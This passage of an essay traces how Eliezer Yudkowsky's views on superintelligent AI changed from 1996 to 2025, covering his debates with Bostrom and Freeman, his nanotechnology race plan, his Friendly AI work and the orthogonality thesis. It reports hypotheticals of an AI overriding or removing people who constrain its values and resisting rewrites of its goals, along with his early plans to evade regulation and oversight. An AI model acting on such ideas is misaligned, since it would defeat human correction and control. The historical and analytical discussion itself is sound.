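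400 × 0.32 + (−300) × (−0.74) = 128 + 222 = 350

In this model the mind can pursue survival forever without any justification. Yudkowsky said that value and justification rarely diverge in most people, but that they often did in him. Goals he thought highly justified could have negative values, so he had to work against his own mind to follow them. If his account of himself was accurate, it is evidence against his prediction, because he could see what he ought to do and still not want to do it.

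The prediction has a precedent in Kant, who held that a perfectly rational being would always do what morality requires. But Kant's idea of a rational being already includes being moved by moral reasons. Yudkowsky's definition of smartness does not, so a mind could be extremely smart by that definition without caring about anyone.

In January 1999 he closed the gap by defining "objective morality" as an unknown physical object that roughly corresponds to human goals and "motivates superintelligences". For all he knew, it might be "some kind of exotic knot of energy". By this definition, superintelligences would have to follow objective morality if it existed, but he had no evidence that it did.

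The Meaning of Life FAQ gave general readers a simpler version. In its opening answer, Yudkowsky wrote, "Our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors." Later he set aside the question of the universe's ultimate purpose and asked why anyone should get up in the morning. He argued that even an AI that started with no goals could reason its way to a goal worth pursuing. But an AI with no goals would have no reason to start reasoning or to act on the result, so someone would have to build it to care about the answer.

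### Bostrom's case for building in morality

Nick Bostrom wrote to the list about both problems in December 1998. He began with a ground rule Yudkowsky had proposed for rational debate about morality: "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you." Bostrom thought this was false, since he had often rationally debated positions he thought he knew were correct. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that the rule was a claim about human nature and that he preferred "to play it safe". The case for haste depends on people not knowing what is moral. If they already know that killing everyone would be wrong, they have a standard for judging a superintelligence before they build it.

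On 6 December the two men reached their main disagreement. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He accepted that a superintelligence should be able to recognise good and bad, but said that whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on how altruistic it was. He concluded that its makers should give it strong moral drives and a morality that places great value on human survival.

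Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". If the makers got the values wrong, those values might conflict with what the AI recognised as good, and it might try to remove the source of the conflict. He imagined an AI with a rigid definition of "human" that kept people alive for ever and forbade them to upload themselves or even to relieve their boredom. He thought small errors would either cancel out or grow with the AI's intelligence, and that nobody could say where they would lead. He gave such "coercions" a 1% chance of producing a paradise rather than extermination. He thought people who enhanced their own minds would need the same restraints, which would make success another hundred times less likely, or about one in 10,000.

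The next day Bostrom (1998) answered that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by "good" and "right", and how they intend the words to apply to particular cases. This is a strong reply to the story about the rigid definition, because the AI's makers would not have to foresee every case. However, they would still have to make the AI care about what people meant.

Yudkowsky didn't really avoid that task himself. He wanted programmers to make the AI look for "*correct* answers, not a particular set of answers", but seeking correct moral answers and acting on them is also a motive, and programmers could fail to build it in. He and Bostrom differed over what the motive should be. Bostrom wanted to protect human survival in particular. Yudkowsky said that making sure the AI was kind to humans would be as immoral as torturing children to death, because it would overrule whatever the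 right answer turned out to be.

By February 1999 Yudkowsky thought that superintelligences "probably don't have goal systems, period". Bostrom objected that intelligent behaviour means smart, purposeful action. The new view also fitted badly with the argument for haste, which starts from what a mind does when it questions its goals. A month later another subscriber, Billy Brown, wrote that he could not see a Power caring about anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms, and Bostrom asked why not.

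### Freeman's case against speed

Even if every step of the argument is right, it shows only that people should create greater minds, not that they should hurry. Freeman made this objection in the letters of November 1996. He wanted the Singularity too, but by the route most likely to get there rather than the fastest. He thought the suffering in the meantime was small compared with what everyone would lose if it never happened.

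Freeman saw some overlap between the two aims. He cited Drexler's idea that the sooner people start work on nanotechnology, the more slowly it will arrive, because the supporting technology will be more primitive and everyone will have longer to prepare. But nobody knew how to build a stable transhuman, let alone a stable society of them. He advised preparing for a long wait by working on life extension, and recommended eating fewer calories as the best method then available.

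Yudkowsky replied that the fastest path was also the most probable one. "The problem at this point isn't lack of technology, it's lack of time," he wrote, and asked how long Freeman thought things would last. Instability didn't trouble him either. He thought even an unstable transhuman could probably reach the Singularity in three months, and would "make the sacrifice" if it didn't survive.

This moves the dispute from ethics to forecasting. If civilisation is likely to destroy itself soon, Freeman's own standard favours speed. Yudkowsky gave him no evidence in these letters that destruction was likely, but he argued the point at length three years later in *The Plan to Singularity*.

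### The race against nanotechnology

In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first.

| Technology | Expected date at the current rate |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010, or earlier |
| AI | 2020 |
| Brain implants or headbands that link people to computers | 2020 |
| People with minds surgically enhanced in childhood | 2030 |
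| Uploading human minds | 2040 |

Yudkowsky had first given nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2012 and a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. He then moved the date earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. By his estimate, AI would therefore arrive ten years too late. But he thought money could speed up AI fairly easily, whereas uploading was too far behind to catch up, so he set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005, for a seed AI.

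Yudkowsky expected powerful organisations to develop nanotechnological weapons as fast as they could and to use them at once for blackmail or attack. He believed that nuclear weapons had built-in limits that made war unlikely, and that these new weapons would lack them. He projected that they would destroy the world if nobody intervened. The urgency of his whole plan rests on this disaster, though he admitted that he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos".

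He also planned for losing the race. Engineers could design survival stations in space in advance, so that part of humanity would escape a war. Programmers could prepare a seed AI to run on the immensely fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible. After a nuclear war, survivors in Australia might need a record of what people had learned about AI. He thought a Singularity would come "sooner or later" as long as some intelligent life was left near the Sun. By then he was using Freeman's standard, under which only the chance of ever reaching a Singularity counted, and a delay mattered only because humanity might not survive it.

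To go faster, Yudkowsky wanted to develop the basic design of the AI, which he called Aicore, as open-source software that anyone could read and improve, like Linux. It would first help programmers write programs and find bugs. Companies would use it to save money, an industry would grow around it, and the resulting improvements would make the seed AI easier to build. He rejected venture capital because investors would want to keep the code secret, leaving him with ten paid developers instead of one paid developer and a thousand volunteers. A nonprofit institute would run the final project, and he thought $100 million to $1 billion would definitely be enough.

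Openness was also meant to keep outsiders from controlling the AI. If the institute's board tried to interfere, the engineers could take the code and leave. Yudkowsky most feared that the board would lose its nerve at the last moment and demand "unworkable Asimov Laws", named after the rules in Isaac Asimov's stories that make robots obey and protect people. He also didn't want a government or a worldwide vote to decide the AI's goals, which he regarded as an engineering question for whoever understood the AI best.

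Yudkowsky also thought supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI and be prepared to "evade those regulations if they are successful". He thought a complete ban in the United States was unlikely, but he wanted copies of the work in several other countries and was ready to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. If governments banned AI altogether, he thought volunteers could send in encrypted code anonymously. In August 1999 he had told the list that with seed AI code, a worldwide computer network and a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory, everything would be over "before anyone has time to panic".

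Yudkowsky soon dropped the open-source part of the plan. In the note he later added at the top of the *Plan*, he wrote that a private research team would design the seed AI.

### When waiting pays

In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky recommended choosing between actions by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value. In his example, one action has a 50% chance of leading to a Singularity and a 30% chance of leading to a nanotechnological war. For another action, the chances are 45% and 20%. He didn't assign values to the outcomes, but if the war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good, and other outcomes count as zero, the second action is better even though it makes a Singularity less likely.

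The same method can test the case for haste. Bostrom had argued in December 1998 that sooner was better as a rule of thumb, but not always, and that people should take as many precautions as they had time for. The following table uses invented numbers. Waiting gives the makers time to halve the chance that the AI turns out badly, but something else may destroy humanity first.

| | Hurry | Wait in a fairly safe world | Wait in a dangerous world |
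|---|---|---|---|
| Something else destroys humanity first | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| The AI turns out badly, if people live to build it | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Things go well | 70% | 76.5% | 63.75% |

Waiting is better when it reduces the risk from AI by more than it increases the risk from other causes. With these numbers, that is true as long as the other dangers stay below about 18%. Someone who expected a nanotechnological war within ten years could accept all of Bostrom's worries about AI and still decide to hurry.

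Yudkowsky went further, telling Bostrom that delay always does harm and that circumstances affect only how much. That follows only if the extra time can't make the AI any safer. If the chance of a bad AI stays at 30%, waiting in the fairly safe world cuts the chance of a good outcome from 70% to 63%, and any added danger, however small, makes hurrying the better choice. So the race against nanotechnology could not by itself justify hurrying in every case. His argument also needed his belief that the Powers would find the right goals by themselves and that human precautions could only interfere.

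## How Yudkowsky came to reject these views

Between 2000 and 2002 Yudkowsky stopped believing that the Powers would find the right goals by themselves. He wrote two accounts of the change, which conflict in places. One is part of a technical document from June 2001, written while his views were still changing. The other is a series of autobiographical posts from September and October 2008, now collected as "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age".

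### Benevolence as a design problem

The Singularity Institute was less than a year old when Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, added a requirement to his seed AI project. The AI would have to help people and not harm them, however far it advanced beyond them, and its programmers would have to make it that way. He divided their work into three problems:

- **Content:** getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly.
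- **Acquisition:** making the AI able to learn what friendliness requires.
- **Structure:** making the AI want to learn it.

Yudkowsky thought that content and acquisition resembled ordinary problems of teaching an AI, and that only structure was unique to Friendly AI. His 1998 plan for an AI that sought correct moral answers had lacked that structure.

His solution was to have the AI treat its knowledge of friendliness as imperfect. The programmers' statements are then evidence about friendliness, as a thermometer reading is evidence about temperature. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right. The plan then has an 81% chance of actually being friendly. The remaining doubt gives the AI a reason to ask questions and accept corrections, because a better-informed version of itself would make better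 choices. The AI would have no such reason if its programmers had declared their first definition true.

Yudkowsky also changed his mind about what happens when an AI rewrites itself. In 1998 he had expected arbitrary goals to wear away. He now thought an AI would try to keep its goals, and used Gandhi as an example. Gandhi could have chosen to become evil, but he didn't want to, because he cared about people and an evil Gandhi would have hurt them. A Friendly AI would reject an unfriendly rewrite for the same reason. An AI with bad goals would protect those too, so the first version matters a great deal. He advised programmers to plan as if even one unrecoverable error would be too many.

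This brought him much closer to Nick Bostrom, whose advice to build moral drives into an AI he had rejected in 1998. He still opposed rules that would restrain an AI against its own wishes. But he no longer left humanity's survival for the Powers to decide, and his plain example of failure was now an AI that "starts killing people".

### What stayed the same in 2001

Yudkowsky kept much of the old programme. He still thought the most likely outcome was a single AI that improved itself extremely fast and soon had nanotechnology. He called nanotechnology the "deadline" for AI, opposed regulation, and thought a worldwide ban impossible. He suggested that anyone who believed in one should first try getting every country to give up nuclear weapons. He still recommended "Staring into the Singularity" to newcomers.

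He also had a new argument for hurrying. As computers get faster, building an AI takes less skill, until someone might do it by accident, but making it friendly takes as much skill as before. Delay would therefore pass the job to less capable people, so he concluded that Friendly AI should arrive soon after the hardware made AI possible. He now worried about the ever faster computers that "Staring into the Singularity" had presented as the way to a better future.

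He also did not expect safety to slow anyone down much. He estimated that even a project in a great hurry would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI.

### Goals without a foundation

In 2001 Yudkowsky also stated the rule behind his earlier search for a self-justifying goal: "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." Human goals come from evolution, and evolution began with chemicals that had no purpose, so by this rule nothing is valid. He now answered that the rule defeats itself, because it also removes any reason to apply it. He thought people could treat their goals as mattering without first finding an ultimate foundation, though he admitted to being "still slightly shaky" on the details. The argument gives people a reason to drop the rule, but it doesn't show that their goals are right.

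By his own account in 2001, he had spent at least a year or two relying entirely on the possibility of an objective morality. He stopped after realising that even if one existed, programmers might have to supply some of its content. Thinking about what they would supply also let him consider what to do if there was no objective morality.

### The mistake as he saw it in 2008

In *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), Yudkowsky traced the error to his admiration for intelligence. His parents had told him that experience mattered more, and he had concluded that people who played down intelligence didn't understand it. When someone objected that being clever has nothing to do with being good, he thought this was obviously false, because his own ethics had taken intelligence to work out and nobody could explain a moral dilemma to a chimpanzee. He inferred that a superintelligence would be supremely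 moral, but the chimpanzee example shows only that some moral reasoning needs intelligence, not that intelligence is enough.

*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) is about Yudkowsky's earlier argument that the possibility that life is meaningless can be ignored in any decision, because every outcome would then have a value of zero. He pointed out that the same would be true if every outcome had a value of 100, because only differences between outcomes affect a choice. He had been treating value as a kind of substance that the universe either contained or lacked, so he never considered that people could have good reason to prefer some outcomes even if no argument could make every mind share that preference.

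Yudkowsky believed his reasoning had failed because he had assumed, without noticing, that what people mean by "right" is the same thing as an argument that would compel any mind.

### The premise that the orthogonality thesis denies

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom named it in a 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will".

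An example makes this plausible. Suppose a superintelligence ranks its possible plans by how much they would help people, then carries out the top one. A second machine is identical except that it carries out the bottom one. It predicts and plans exactly as well as the first and can know everything the first knows about morality, but it uses that knowledge to pick the plan that helps people least.

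In 1996 Yudkowsky had argued that a self-justifying goal would hold for every mind. This combines two claims: that the goal would be correct whoever was considering it, and that any mind clever enough to discover it would pursue it. The orthogonality thesis denies only the second claim, so someone can accept the thesis and still believe in objective moral truths. The thesis is also only about which minds are possible, not how likely people are to build a dangerous one.

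Yudkowsky had reached much the same view before the thesis had a name. In the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*, he called objective morality "probably nonexistent". He defined it as a set of facts that would persuade any general intelligence, even one that started with no desires, to pursue a particular goal. In a stronger version, the facts would persuade even a mind whose goals were directly opposed.

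### The first doubt

In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), Yudkowsky dated his first doubt to 2000. At the time he thought he had proved that if anything was right, building a superintelligence was right, and that nobody could therefore have a legitimate reason to fight over it. Then he wondered whether some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless.

He could answer from his theory that if life is meaningless, respecting people's wishes isn't right either. But those people would still have a reason to oppose his project and support one that protected them. Their opposition would hinder his project even if life turned out to have a meaning. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and presumably did not want to die. Yudkowsky felt that he owed a donor an honest account of what the money was for.

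He therefore tried to work out how programmers could write a fallback morality into an AI. He came to think this work mattered more than his reasons for starting it. For the first time, he had to describe a morality in enough detail to program it, and he could not appeal to a mysterious rightness that greater minds would explain.

The donor does not appear in the 2001 explanation, but in both accounts Yudkowsky changed his mind once he asked what programmers would have to specify. The accounts conflict over how far his views had changed by 2001. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), he recalled that in 2001 he still regarded Friendly AI as a precaution for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". But by June 2001 he was already saying that objective morality probably didn't exist. The 2001 document is better evidence than his later recollections, which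 he said he didn't trust, and in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he wrote that reading his old writings was "too much pain".

### Why his plans did not change until late 2002

Yudkowsky thought the small concession had made it easier to avoid the large one. With Friendly AI as a backup, he could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, and adjust his arguments each time without changing his strategy. Before 2000 he had wanted any superintelligence, by any method that looked promising. After the first doubt he gave up the open-source project but still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had the money. *Creating Friendly AI* supports this part of his memory, since it adds friendliness to the old plan as a fairly small extra job.

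Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated his real break with these views to late 2002. By then he had begun to think of intelligence as optimization, a process that steers the world towards a small set of outcomes. Looking back, he concluded that his 1997 AI proposals would have killed everyone if they had worked.

He had previously allowed for mistakes only in theory. Even after accepting that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, "I still believed the Singularity was invulnerable." (The collected edition has "intelligence explosion" in place of "Singularity".) Now he understood that even the best available project could fall short of what was needed. He decided to stop and say that he was not ready to write code, though he expected to lose a good deal of standing among AI researchers.

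In *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008), he described the belief underneath the others, that human extinction "was not allowed". To get rid of it, he used a thought experiment based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, a big enough grid could contain living, thinking beings. If the rules led to those beings suffering horribly, nothing would prevent it, because the rules only involve counting neighbours. He thought our own universe offers no more protection.

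A reader of the 2008 posts found a message Yudkowsky sent on 9 December 2002. He wrote that he would welcome research into enhancing human intelligence if someone would pay at least $100 million a year for it, and added that "Moore's Law goes on ticking". The reader couldn't tell whether the message came before or after the realisation, but Yudkowsky still felt short of time that December.

### From speed to a ban

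Yudkowsky calls his work up to 2002 "completely obsolete", including *Creating Friendly AI* and The Low Beyond, but he has not rejected every claim in them. In 2008 he still described intelligence as "the lever that lifts worlds". Later that year, in a debate with Hanson, he argued that a single self-improving AI could suddenly overtake the rest of the world.

His views on government changed much later than his views on morality. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he still thought his younger self had been largely right that governments would handle AI badly. But by 2023 he was asking them to intervene. According to doc.surf, he wrote an article for *Time* magazine that year calling for international agreements and a total halt to AI development.

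In 1999 Yudkowsky was prepared to move his project to China to escape a ban. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, whoever built it, and that countries should agree to stop developing it.

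| | 1996 to 1999 | 2001 | 2008 | 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would a superintelligence be moral without special design? | Almost certainly | Probably not | No | No |
| When should people build one? | As soon as possible | Soon, with friendliness built in | When they know it is safe | Not with anything like current methods |
| Should governments stop it? | No | No, and they couldn't | He doubted they would act sensibly | Yes, by international agreement |
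| Could an AI improve itself very suddenly? | Yes | Yes, perhaps within hours | Yes | Yes |

### Does the reversal count for or against him?

There is a good case that his change of mind counts in his favor. Yudkowsky gave up the belief on which he had based his career, identified the faulty assumption, and published an unflattering account of how he had defended it. In Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he advised people who make a mistake to "just say 'Oops'" and admit that they were not even a little right. He was talking about religion, but in 2008 he had judged his own earlier views the same way.

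But he was slow to take that advice. Bostrom told him in December 1998 that an intelligent being can be wicked, and Yudkowsky took about four years to accept the implications. By his account, even his first doubt came from his own reflections and not from a critic. This gives some reason to expect that arguing him out of his present views would also take a long time.

Under Yudkowsky's post about his 2002 break with these views, a commenter named Cormac asked how much Yudkowsky's "gross past failures" had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. Cormac added that Yudkowsky still wrote like someone who had never admitted a failure.

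Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thought the new plan was risky too. He expected anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design to miss important things, and probably to finish after someone less careful. Yudkowsky replied that people who wanted to go ahead without understanding the basic problems always warned that someone else would win the race. He said he could learn from their mistake, but conceded that "reversed stupidity is not intelligence", meaning that doing the opposite of something foolish isn't necessarily wise.

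The reversal is more relevant to his confidence than to his arguments, because readers can judge for themselves whether intelligence guarantees good motives. But the prediction that everyone will die also depends on whether current methods can give an AI good motives and whether people would get a second chance if the first attempt failed. The orthogonality thesis settles neither question, so his certainty about them warrants some of the same caution as his certainty in 1996.

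Yudkowsky's overconfidence at 17 is weak evidence that he exaggerates the danger of AI at 46. His two clearest misjudgements were that superintelligence would be moral and that making it friendly would be a small part of the work. Both made AI look safer than he later believed it was.
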